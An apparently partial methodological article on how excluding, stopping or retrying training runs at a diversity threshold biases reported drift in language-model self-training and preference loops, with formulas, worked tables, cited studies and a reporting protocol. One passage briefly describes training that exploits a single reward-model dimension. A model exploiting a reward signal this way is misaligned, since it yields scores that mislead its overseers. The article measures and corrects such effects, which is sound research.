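The bias also occurs with larger samples and milder thresholds. Suppose the model writes ten answers, and the experimenter drops every run in which the chance that two draws differ, $D$, is below 0.2. This removes the runs with nine or ten A's (38% of runs) and almost no others. A's average share in the remaining runs is 72%, a drift of −8 points after one round. If the threshold were the starting diversity of 0.32, only runs with a share between 20% and 80% would remain, so A's share could not have risen in any of them.

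### Random drift over many rounds

Over more rounds, the surviving runs move further from the true average. Suppose the two-answer loop draws $n$ answers in each round, as in the Wright-Fisher model. Kimura (1955) solved this process in *Solution of a Process of Random Genetic Drift with a Continuous Model*, and Crow and Kimura, in *Some Genetic Problems in Natural Populations*, summarise the result. Let $u(x,t)$ be the density of runs that still have both answers and in which A's share is $x$ after $t$ rounds. If $n$ is large, the density changes at the rate

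$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{2n}\,\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\big[x(1-x)\,u\big]$$

Suppose that $u$ is the same at every $x$. The second derivative of $x(1-x)$ is −2, so the right side equals $-u/n$ everywhere. The density then falls by the same fraction at every share, and the distribution stays flat. Kimura showed that the surviving runs approach this flat distribution from any starting share $p$:

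$$u(x,t) \approx 6p(1-p)\,e^{-t/n}$$

A flat distribution between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5, so in the long run the survivors show an average drift of −30 points if A started at 80%, +30 if it started at 20%, and none if it started at 50%.

*An introduction to the mathematical structure of the Wright–Fisher model* (Tran, Hofrichter and Jost, 2012) gives a full solution that also covers the earlier rounds. The table shows its results for a start at 80% with 100 answers per round.

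| Rounds | Runs that still have both answers | Average share of A in those runs | Apparent drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 78% | −2 points |
| 50 | 60% | 68% | −12 points |
| 100 | 35% | 57% | −23 points |
| 200 | 13% | 51% | −29 points |

The average over all runs is 80% in every row. After 100 rounds, about 60% of all runs produce only A and 5% produce only B, and leaving out collapsed runs removes both groups. The bias is small while few runs have collapsed, so random sampling alone would hardly distort a short experiment with large samples, but selection and preference training can make runs collapse much sooner.

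With three answers, each answer's average share approaches one third in the runs that keep all three, and the number of these runs falls three times as fast. A stricter diversity threshold therefore leaves fewer runs, and their average depends even less on where the model started.

### A formula for the bias

Real drift scores and diversity measures are rarely as simple as two shares. A common approximation treats the drift and the final diversity of the runs as *jointly normal*, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Let the drift have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs, and let $\rho$ be its correlation with final diversity. The drift of a single run is then

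$$\Delta = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,v + e$$

where $v$ is the run's diversity in standard deviations above the mean, and $e$ is the part of its drift that is unrelated to diversity. Excluding the least diverse runs raises the average of $v$ but leaves the average of $e$ at zero. If the experimenter excludes a fraction $q$ of the runs, the threshold $a$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. The average $v$ of the kept runs is

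$$\lambda = \frac{\varphi(a)}{1-q}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The kept runs therefore have

$$\text{mean drift} = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2\lambda(\lambda - a)}$$

Sørensen (2022) derives the shift in the mean this way in *Truncation, Censoring, and Selectivity*, and Manjunath and Wilhelm (2012) cover the general case with any number of variables.

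Suppose the true mean drift is 10 points with a standard deviation of 8, the correlation is −0.6, and the experimenter leaves out the least diverse 30% of runs. Then $a$ is −0.52 and $\lambda$ is 0.50. The reported drift falls to 10 − 0.6 × 8 × 0.50 ≈ 7.6, and its standard deviation falls to about 7.2. The exclusion hides about a quarter of the drift and makes the runs look more consistent than they are. The table gives the reported drift for other cases.

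| Runs excluded | Correlation −0.6 | Correlation 0 | Correlation +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 30% | 7.6 | 10 | 12.4 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 10 | 13.8 |
| 70% | 4.4 | 10 | 15.6 |

The correlation between drift and diversity is negative when the runs that drifted furthest also lost the most diversity. This is likely in the later rounds of a loop with a judge, because selection reduces the variety among the answers. The correlation can be positive in the early rounds if the judge favours a rare answer. Suppose answer B starts at 20%, and the judge's preference gives each of ten kept answers a 40% chance of being B. The average drift is +20 points. If the experimenter drops the runs with $D$ below 0.42, most of the excluded runs are ones where B grew little or not at all, and the reported drift rises to +24 points. The same threshold could therefore exaggerate drift in one round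 and understate it a few rounds later.

A correlation of zero removes the bias in the mean, and with jointly normal variables it also leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With other distributions, leaving runs out can still change the standard deviation. If A and B start at 50% each and the model trains on two random answers, half of the runs collapse, equally often onto A and onto B. The average share of A is 50% with or without the collapsed runs, but leaving them out reduces the standard deviation between runs from 35 points to zero, which makes the loop seem perfectly stable.

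The formula is only approximate when the distribution is far from normal. In the first example, where A started at 80%, it gives a bias of −23 points instead of the actual −30.

Adding runs reduces the random error in the reported drift but not the bias. With 1,000 runs and 30% excluded, the standard error is about 0.3 points, while the bias is still 2.4. Excluding runs can also distort comparisons between two loops. If both have a true mean drift of 10 points and a correlation of −0.6, but one loses 10% of its runs to the threshold and the other loses 50%, the reported drifts are 9.1 and 6.2, a difference of almost 3 points that comes entirely from the exclusion rates.

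Readers who see only the remaining runs will find it hard to detect the problem. In these runs, the correlation between drift and diversity weakens from −0.6 to about −0.47, because excluding the others narrows the range of diversity. The distribution of drift also becomes slightly skewed. Arnold, Beaver and colleagues (1993) studied this distribution in *The Nontruncated Marginal of a Truncated Bivariate Normal Distribution* and found that even a large sample may contain no information about its skewness.

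### Studies in which only some runs collapse

Leaving runs out matters most when runs with identical settings end very differently. Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, found this in *distillation*, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher. Their 1.5-billion-parameter student had to pick the right software function for each request in a healthcare application. They compared eight training methods, with three to six random seeds each, and published the accuracy of every run. They counted a run as collapsed if its test accuracy was below 55%. The last column shows what they would have reported had they dropped the collapsed runs.

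| Method | Runs | Collapsed | Mean accuracy, all runs | Mean accuracy without collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 6 | 0 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Teacher introduced late | 4 | 0 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Teacher's ranking only | 4 | 0 | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Teacher and paraphrase training | 4 | 0 | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Paraphrase training only | 5 | 1 | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| Teacher weighted by its confidence | 4 | 0 | 73.9% | 73.9% |
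| Standard distillation | 5 | 2 | 61.1% | 75.1% |
| Teacher only where it is correct | 3 | 1 | 57.1% | 85.2% |

The last method would move from eighth place to first, and the standard deviation of its runs would fall from 48.7 points to 1.9. The method that weights the teacher by its confidence would fall to last place, although none of its runs collapsed. Its worst run reached 64.9%, just high enough to be included in the average.

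This is an extreme case because the runs are excluded using the same measure as the result, so leaving them out can only raise the mean. A diversity threshold would usually be less closely related to drift. There are also few seeds, and the first-place average comes from two runs. But the example shows how much a ranking of methods can depend on excluding a few runs.

The collapsed run of that last method scored 0.9%. The model wrote a plausible chain of reasoning, then stopped at a single Chinese character before naming a function. It also scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency between paraphrases, because it failed in the same way on each. A consistency threshold would have kept this run, so which failures are excluded from the average depends on the measure used.

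Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found even more frequent collapse outside language modelling. They trained networks to predict a simulated moon landing and used the predictions to plan the lander's moves. Five of eight runs that differed only in their seeds collapsed, meaning that their landing scores fell sharply late in training. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card, where its smoothed score fell from a peak of 99 to around −32, but not on another, where the score peaked at 168 and ended around 158. An average over only the three runs that didn't collapse would leave out the more common outcome of this training procedure.

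The survivors can be a minority in preference training too. In *ECHO* (2026), a study of vocabulary collapse during preference optimisation, 14 of 17 base-model lineages collapsed within six times the base training budget. An average over the other three would mainly describe unusually robust models. Excluding the same proportion of runs in the earlier example with a correlation of −0.6 would reduce the reported drift from 10 points to about 3, though the comparison is loose because lineages differ in more than their random draws.

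*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports four independent runs of a small model, OPT-125m, over ten rounds of training on its own output. The runs performed so similarly that leaving one out would have changed little. But four runs can easily miss an occasional collapse. If one run in five collapses, there is a 41% chance that none of the four will.

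No published experiment with a preference loop appears to report drift both with and without the excluded runs, so the size of the bias in practice is unmeasured. The examples above show that it can be large, but predicting the bias for a particular loop would require knowing the correlation between drift and diversity across its runs. Estimating that correlation would take many repeated runs from the same starting model.

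The excluded runs may also differ in their settings from the runs that are kept. In Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, the three runs whose branching factor collapsed combined the weakest penalties with the most training pairs. A diversity threshold would remove exactly these runs, and an analysis of the rest would underestimate the effect of a weak penalty.

### When exclusion is defensible

Experimenters can reasonably drop a run that broke for a technical reason, such as corrupted data or a faulty random seed. They should set the exclusion rule before they see the drift, and the rule should describe the fault itself. Liu and Han found a fault of this kind in loops that reused one seed for all prompts in every round. Experimenters can check the settings for the reused seed and drop every run that has it.

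A diversity threshold would be a poor substitute for that check. It would pass SmolLM2-1.7B, the one model the faulty seed barely changed, and Granite-3.3-2B's incoherent run with independent seeds, where perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model peaked near 670. In other loops, a threshold would remove runs that lost diversity through ordinary sampling or selection, the effects the experiment is meant to measure.

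Exclusion is also defensible if the question is explicitly about usable models. A developer who trains ten models and releases only those that stay diverse needs to know how the released models behave. In the two-answer example, the released models would give A half the time. But the whole shift away from A would come from the developer's choice among the finished models, not from training. A report on usable models should therefore give the number of runs that failed the threshold, so readers can see how selective the result is.

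Experimenters can also require the starting model to have a minimum diversity, measured before the first round. The result then applies only to models that meet this minimum, but the requirement does not select runs by their outcome.

### Reporting all runs

The simplest remedy is to report the drift of every run and mark those below the diversity threshold. This needs no statistical assumptions, but the experimenter has to finish and measure the collapsed runs. It works less well when a trait score means little for a collapsed model, as with Roe and colleagues' "lucky" model, which answered mostly in emojis. It is then clearer to report how many runs collapsed, and how many of the others had a higher trait score and how many a lower one, alongside any average.

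Experimenters can also report the result for a range of thresholds, starting with no exclusion, to show whether a conclusion depends on the threshold. In Sumit and colleagues' data, standard distillation averages 61.1% across all runs, 75.1% without those below 55%, and 81.6% without those below 65%. The last figure is close to the 82.6% of training without a teacher, so a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that distillation does no harm. A result that stays the same across all thresholds is more convincing, as long as the range includes the full set of runs.

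### Estimating results for missing runs

The remaining methods are for runs whose drift nobody measured, perhaps because the experimenter deleted the models. If their final diversity is known, one can fit a straight line to drift against diversity among the surviving runs and extend it below the threshold. Excluding runs by diversity weakens the correlation but does not bias the slope. The method assumes that the relation stays straight below the threshold, where there are no drift measurements to confirm it. It can't be used in the two-draw example, because all the surviving runs have the same diversity.

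Without such an assumption, one can only calculate limits on how far the missing runs drifted. Suppose a trait score started at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, 30% of the runs are missing, and the others drifted upward by an average of 7.6 points. The missing runs could have drifted by anything from −50 to +50 points. The average drift over all runs therefore lies between −9.7 and +20.3, so even its direction is unknown.

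The economist David Lee devised narrower limits, known as *trimming bounds*, for comparisons between two groups. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns ten runs to a loop with a judge and ten to a control loop that keeps random answers. Six runs survive with the judge, with an average drift of 8. Nine survive in the control loop, with one drift at each whole number from −4 to 4. Comparing the two averages gives an effect of 8 points, but the control group probably includes about three runs that would have collapsed under the judge.

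Nobody can tell which three these are, so the method calculates the effect for both extremes. If they are the three highest, the other six average −1.5 and the judge's effect is 9.5 points. If they are the three lowest, the other six average 1.5 and the effect is 6.5 points. The effect lies between 6.5 and 9.5 points, apart from random error, which is large with so few runs.

The bounds apply only to runs that would survive in both loops, not to the full set. They also assume that the judge can cause a collapse but never prevent one, which may be false if a judge sometimes keeps a run from collapsing by favouring a rare answer. Whether a run would survive in both loops is itself uncertain when the same seed can collapse on one graphics card and not on another, as Smolyanskiy and Shock observed.

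*Inverse-probability weighting* tries to recover the average over all runs. It weights each surviving run by 1 divided by its estimated chance of surviving, so runs that were less likely to survive count for more, to represent similar runs that are missing. Suppose 50 of 100 runs had high diversity after the first round and the other 50 had low diversity.

| Diversity after the first round | Runs | Survivors | Average drift of survivors | Weight of each survivor |
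|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 6 | 1.11 |
| Low | 50 | 15 | 14 | 3.33 |

The plain average drift over the 60 surviving runs is 8. Weighting each group to count as its original 50 runs raises the average to 10. The weighted average is correct only if, within each group, the missing runs drifted as much on average as the surviving ones, and if every kind of run had some chance of surviving.

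Both conditions fail in the two-answer example. All runs start from the same model with the same settings, so nothing measured beforehand predicts which ones will collapse. Weighting by the final share would not work either, because every run that ends with only A is left out, and no remaining run has that final share.

Useful predictors can also be hard to find. Smolyanskiy and Shock tested 108 summaries of their models and recorded data, and none predicted collapse better than chance after they allowed for the number of summaries tried. The best had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the first set of runs, but −0.17 and −0.09 in two tests on new runs. Weights based on it would have seemed justified at first but would then have failed to correct the average.

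## Stopping a run or rejecting a round at a threshold

Experimenters can also apply a diversity threshold during a run. When a round's diversity falls below the threshold, they can stop the run and keep its final value, or stop it and report the value from the previous round. They can instead reject the round and retry it from the previous model, or change the training and let the run continue. These four rules can produce very different drifts even when no part of the loop favours either answer.

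### Four rules applied to one loop

In the loop from the previous section, a model gives answer A 80% of the time and trains on two random answers. In this example, the experimenters act whenever the two answers are the same. If they change the training, they mix in an equal amount of data from the original model, so the new share of A is halfway between its share of the two answers and 80%. The table gives the share of A after one round under each rule.

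| Rule | Both A (64% of runs) | One of each (32%) | Both B (4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and keep the final value | 100% | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Stop and report the last value above the threshold | 80% | 50% | 80% | 70.4% |
| Reject the round and retry | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mix in original data and continue | 90% | 50% | 40% | 75.2% |

Keeping the final value leaves the average at 80%. Reporting the earlier value instead lowers the average, because it leaves out many rises to 100% and only a few falls to 0%.

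Retrying has the largest effect, because a round passes only if it contains one of each answer, which takes about three attempts on average. The result equals the average over surviving runs in the previous section, but here the retry rule causes the drift by making every model end up giving A half the time.

Mixing in original data also changes the average, because the rule pulls back runs that went to A far more often than runs that went to B. If the experimenters mixed in the same amount every round regardless of diversity, the average would stay at 80%.

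### When stopping leaves the average unchanged

A trait has no average direction if its expected value after the next round always equals its current value, whatever has happened so far. By the *optional stopping theorem*, experimenters can then stop such a run whenever they like, within a fixed maximum number of rounds, without changing the average final value. Let $X_t$ be the trait score after round $t$, $T$ the maximum number of rounds and $\tau$ the round in which the run stops. The total drift is

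$$X_\tau - X_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,(X_t - X_{t-1})$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if round $t$ takes place and 0 if the run has already stopped. The experimenters decide whether to run a round before they know its result, so each term averages zero, and so does the sum. The decision can depend on diversity, on the trait score or on anything else they have seen so far. But they must include the round that triggered the stop and keep every run.

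The fixed maximum also matters because, on an unlimited scale, even a random walk with no tendency to rise will eventually gain 10 points. If every run stops only when it reaches that gain, the average drift is +10.

Dividing each run's drift by its length can bias the results even when the experimenters keep every run. Suppose a score is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 points each round, every rise also stops the run by pushing diversity below the threshold, and runs last at most two rounds.

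| Course of the run | Share of runs | Rounds | Final drift | Drift per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises and stops | 50% | 1 | +10 | +10 |
| Falls, then rises | 25% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls twice | 25% | 2 | −20 | −10 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 0 | +2.5 |

The final drift averages zero, but the drift per round averages +2.5 because the runs that rose were short. Dividing the total drift of all runs by their total number of rounds gives the correct average, zero. Discarding the runs that stopped after one round would leave an average final drift of −10.

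If a trait tends to drift in one direction, stopping early reduces its total drift. At an average of 2 points per round, runs that stop after an average of 12 rounds drift by an average of 24 points, compared with 40 over the planned 20 rounds. Total drift is therefore hard to interpret without the number of rounds.

Some experimenters stop when a measure of drift passes a threshold. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a model improve its answers to 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles. A drift index above 0.44 was one of several conditions for ending a task. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in each of the three subject areas, but stopping tasks above 0.44 helps to keep the average low. The paper is also inconsistent about how the tasks ended. It gives the share that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and its total of 3,780 cycles equals 20 for every task,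 as if none had stopped early.

### False alarms from repeated checks

Experimenters measure diversity on a finite sample of answers, so a healthy model can fall below the threshold by chance. Suppose this happens in 2% of checks and the checks are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 rounds is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

To keep the total at 5%, the chance per check would have to be about 0.26%. If the experimenters use the same prompts in every round, the errors tend to repeat, which usually brings the total below 33%.

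One remedy that takes little compute is to draw new answers from the same model after an alarm and stop only if the second measurement is also below the threshold. This cuts the chance of a false stop over 20 rounds to about 0.8%. It also misses more real collapses. If one check would catch a collapse 90% of the time, two independent checks would both catch it 81% of the time.

Under the retry rule, noise can cause a bad round to be accepted. If every attempt produces a model that is truly below the threshold, but each has a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts will pass. A real fall can also be temporary, but a stopping rule ends a run at its first fall. Zhang and colleagues allowed for recovery between rounds in their forecasts of rare outputs.

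Diversity is worth monitoring directly because other measures may not reveal its loss. According to *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), the entropy of a model's predictions can shrink while its validation scores stay stable or even improve. But a warning signal is useful only if it separates failing runs from healthy ones without too many false alarms.

*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) compared warning methods at similar false-alarm rates. A method passed only if it raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of the control cases, so that no method could look better just by raising more alarms. The data came from two stock-market crises and from simulated film recommendations for 40,339 users. No method, including Mullett's own, had a setting within the required range. Mullett's method raised no alarms at all in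 its main setting.

This result is weaker evidence about prediction than it seems. On the film data, the method closest to the range had a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and caught 11% of the collapses. It was clearly better than chance but failed because it raised too few false alarms. The market data had only 38 control cases, so a method could fall within the range only if it raised exactly two false alarms.

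On the film data, the average diversity of users whose recommendations later collapsed was only 0.17 standard deviations below that of the others. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of healthy cases would catch only 7% of the collapses. Mullett did not run the matched comparison on language models. The language-model data came from a graph published by Shumailov and colleagues, and the "diversity" measure was the inverse of the spread in perplexity between runs with different seeds. It therefore fell as the runs moved apart and did not reflect the variety of any one model's answers.

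### The highest of several noisy scores

Trait scores are noisy too, so reporting the highest of several readings exaggerates the trait. If a trait stays constant and each reading has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of five readings is on average 5.8 points above the true score. With 17 readings, it is about 9 points above.

This affects how Roe and colleagues classified runs. They called a run amplifying if, in any round from the fourth on, it scored at least 15 points above the *seed model*, the trait-bearing model they started from. An eight-round run has five chances to meet this condition, and a 20-round run has 17.

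Error in the seed model's score matters even more, because every later score is compared with it. If all scores had noise of 5 points, about 6% of eight-round runs with no real change would count as amplifying. That share would fall to 0.7% if the seed model's score were known exactly, so measuring the seed model several times helps avoid false positives with little extra work. The actual rate may be lower than 6% if the scoring noise was below 5 points.

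The rule also counts temporary rises. A run that gains 16 points in the fourth round and is 10 points below its starting score by the eighth still counts as amplifying. Without an equivalent rule for falls, the count can't show whether large rises are more common than large falls.

Repeating the experiments is a better test, because a run that met the condition by luck is unlikely to do so again. Roe and colleagues ran the supervised repeats mentioned earlier from unchanged seed models, and an equal number in which they also retrained the seed model. The table shows how many repeats amplified.

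| Trait | Original seed model | Retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued weights | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Flattery | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss, constant learning rate | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bliss, falling learning rate | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

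Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successes with the original seed model. Only 7 of the 110 repeats for other traits amplified the trait, about the rate that the assumed scoring noise alone would produce. But all five flattery successes came from ten repeats of one setting, which would rarely happen by chance.

Amplification succeeded only once with retrained seed models, but Roe and colleagues explain that retraining often failed to install the trait, so this result does not show that amplification is almost impossible to reproduce. They had searched for the smallest number of examples that would bring the trait to a given level, and tiny changes in that number had large effects. For hopelessness, 14 examples brought the trait to the 5% level, 16 brought it to the 40% level, and 18 took it past 80%. With a new random seed, the same number of examples often left the model near its original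 score. A fairer test would measure the retrained seed models' scores again before the first round and count only the models that had acquired the trait.

### Keeping a change only if it scores better

Noise has further effects when the score also decides what the loop keeps. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions while its weights stay the same. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites and scores them on a small set of test questions, the selection set. The loop keeps the highest-scoring rewrite if it beats the current instructions. Otherwise it keeps the current instructions, which is similar to rejecting a training round whose score is too low.

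In their model, the measured gain of rewrite $k$ over the current instruction is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the true gain, $c$ is an error common to all the rewrites, because they face the same questions and the same current instruction, and $\eta_k$ is the rewrite's own error. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true gains and $e$ that of the rewrites' own errors. The score's reliability is then

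$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

The highest-scoring of four rewrites beats their average score by about $1.03\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, but only a fraction $h^2$ of this lead reflects a real difference in quality. This is the breeder's equation from the earlier section on selection, with $h^2$ now being the reliability of the scores.

Suppose $s$ is 3 points and $e$ is 6. The winner appears to lead by 6.9 points but really leads by 1.4. This overstatement, here 5.5 points, is called the *winner's curse*. With 16 times as many questions, $e$ falls to 1.5 and the overstatement falls to 0.7.

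The bias is worse if most changes are harmful. If a change lowers the score by 6 points and the total measurement noise is also 6 points, the change has a 16% chance of appearing to be an improvement. When it does, the average reported gain is about 3 points. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

When a loop reuses the same questions, an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*. It can block good changes as well as harmful ones. In *VHarness-SRSI*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the same inflation in a loop that rewrites the code around a video model. They add a second source of error, which is that changes can fit the particular test questions. In their experiments, scores on the selection set exceeded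 those on new questions by 2.0 points when the model proposing changes saw only which answers were right, and by 3.2 points when it also saw the questions and videos.

In their preregistered main experiment, Hu and Tang used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, ran eight random seeds per setting, and measured true accuracy on 600 separate questions. The loops' own final scores exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with a selection set of 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Larger selection sets also led to larger true gains on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

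They also tested stricter rules for accepting a rewrite. For small selection sets, the table compares these rules with *greedy* acceptance, which keeps the best rewrite whenever it beats the current instruction.

| Rule | Accepts the best rewrite if | True accuracy compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | its improvement is significant at the 5% level | −7.4 and −12.3 points on TREC for the two models |
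| Select, then confirm | it wins on one half of the questions and also beats the current instruction on the other | −1.6 points on average |
| Bayesian rule | its estimated gain is positive after allowing for noise and for results from a pilot study | −2.1 points on average |

No rule improved the complete runs, although the average differences for the last two rules were small enough to be due to chance. On TREC, strict rules probably did badly because the first rewrite usually brought a large real gain, and with so few questions they could easily reject it. Lock-in may also have made greedy acceptance stricter than it appears.

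The theory fits these loops only roughly. For rewrites accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, close to the forecast of 9.0. But the overstatement was 12.9 points on one task, where the forecast was 7.0, and 1.9 on another, where the forecast was 5.9. The forecast also doesn't cover later rounds, because it assumes new questions each time.

A separate test set is more useful than a stricter rule for measuring how much a loop has gained. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had not used for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. Detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions. The same precaution makes sense for training loops with a diversity threshold,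 where a round's reported diversity should come from different answers than those used to decide whether the round passes.

### Correcting a run and letting it continue

Experimenters can avoid both stopping and retrying by adjusting the training when a warning appears. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, built a controller of this kind. Their reward model compares answers along three dimensions, which roughly correspond to contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. The controller tracks each dimension's share of the total variance in the scores. If training begins to exploit one dimension, that dimension's share tends to grow. The drift index is the KL divergence of the current shares from the initial ones:

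$$\mathcal{D}(t) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(t)} \ln\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}$$

where $\alpha_l^{(t)}$ is the share of dimension $l$ at step $t$. If three equal shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, the index rises from 0 to 0.46. When it exceeds a threshold, the controller gives the dominant dimension less weight and the others more, and strengthens the penalty for departing from the reference model. It relaxes these changes gradually once the index is back below the threshold.

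Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without the controller and measured the models' length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The controller made little difference after one pass through the data. With the larger of two reward models, it raised the win rate by 3.7 percentage points after three passes and 8.7 after five. A very low threshold gave worse results than no controller, because the corrections began before the model had learned useful differences between the dimensions.

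The controller does not measure the diversity of the answers. If the variance in each of the three dimensions fell by 90%, their shares would stay the same and the index would remain at zero. Umer and colleagues give no guarantee that the corrections settle, and they warn that badly chosen settings could make the index oscillate. They used a single base model, so the best threshold for another loop is unknown.

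A controller keeps every run in the results, but it also changes the loop. Drift in runs with a controller therefore has to be compared with drift in separate runs without one, starting from the same model.

### A parallel in clinical trials

Medical researchers compared 91 trials that stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same questions that did not stop early. The pooled ratio of relative risks was 0.71. If the completed trials showed that a treatment reduced the risk of a bad outcome to 80% of its usual level, the stopped trials would typically have shown a reduction to 57%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, and it did not depend on whether the trial had a formal stopping rule.

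The letter *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* objected that this comparison, by Bassler and colleagues, contained a logical error. One problem is that the trials that continue are also a selected group, because those with the most favourable early results have stopped, so the comparison does not measure the bias of stopped trials alone. According to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, Schou and Marschner calculated that this selection typically biases the estimates of the remaining trials by about 10% to 20%. They found that including the stopped trials makes the pooled estimate almost unbiased.

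The example with runs of one and two rounds shows why. A trial's result is an average over its patients, much like drift per round, and trials that stop early are short and have high averages. Weighting each trial by its size largely corrects this. *Reflections on meta analyses involving trials stopped early* (2013) likewise concludes that pooled results are only trivially too high if the stopping rules are appropriate. But stopped trials can still dominate a pooled result if few other trials follow or if the others appear late.

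The size of the effect in the medical trials does not apply to training loops, because those trials were stopped based on the same result they were measuring, whereas a diversity threshold may be only weakly related to drift.

### A protocol for reporting

Reports of medical trials also often leave out information readers need. In *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, a review of 143 stopped trials, 94% of the reports omitted at least one important item, such as the planned sample size or whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends that authors report how often they looked at the results, what prompted each look, who decided whether to continue, and whether they had planned all this in advance.

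For a training loop, experimenters should do the following before the first round:

- fix the maximum number of rounds, the diversity measure, the threshold and the number of answers per check
- estimate the false-alarm rate over the whole run by measuring an unchanged model repeatedly
- write down what happens after an alarm, including the maximum number of retries and any change to the training
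- choose the round in which they will measure the trait, instead of picking the highest score afterwards.

During the run, researchers should use one sample of answers to decide whether to stop or reject a round, and a separate sample for the results they report. They should also save every rejected round with its diversity and trait scores, since comparing accepted and rejected rounds shows how strongly the threshold selects for the trait. Whoever decides whether to stop should not see the trait scores.

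The results should include the final value of every run, with the round that triggered the stop, and the number of rounds each run lasted. An average rate of drift should be the total drift divided by the total number of rounds.

Experimenters can estimate what would have happened without the threshold by letting a random selection of the runs that trigger it continue to the planned end. Suppose 8 of 20 runs fall below the threshold and 2 of the 8, picked at random, continue. Each of these two counts four times in the average, and each of the 12 runs that never triggered the threshold counts once. The estimate is imprecise with so few runs, but it requires no assumption about how drift and diversity are related.
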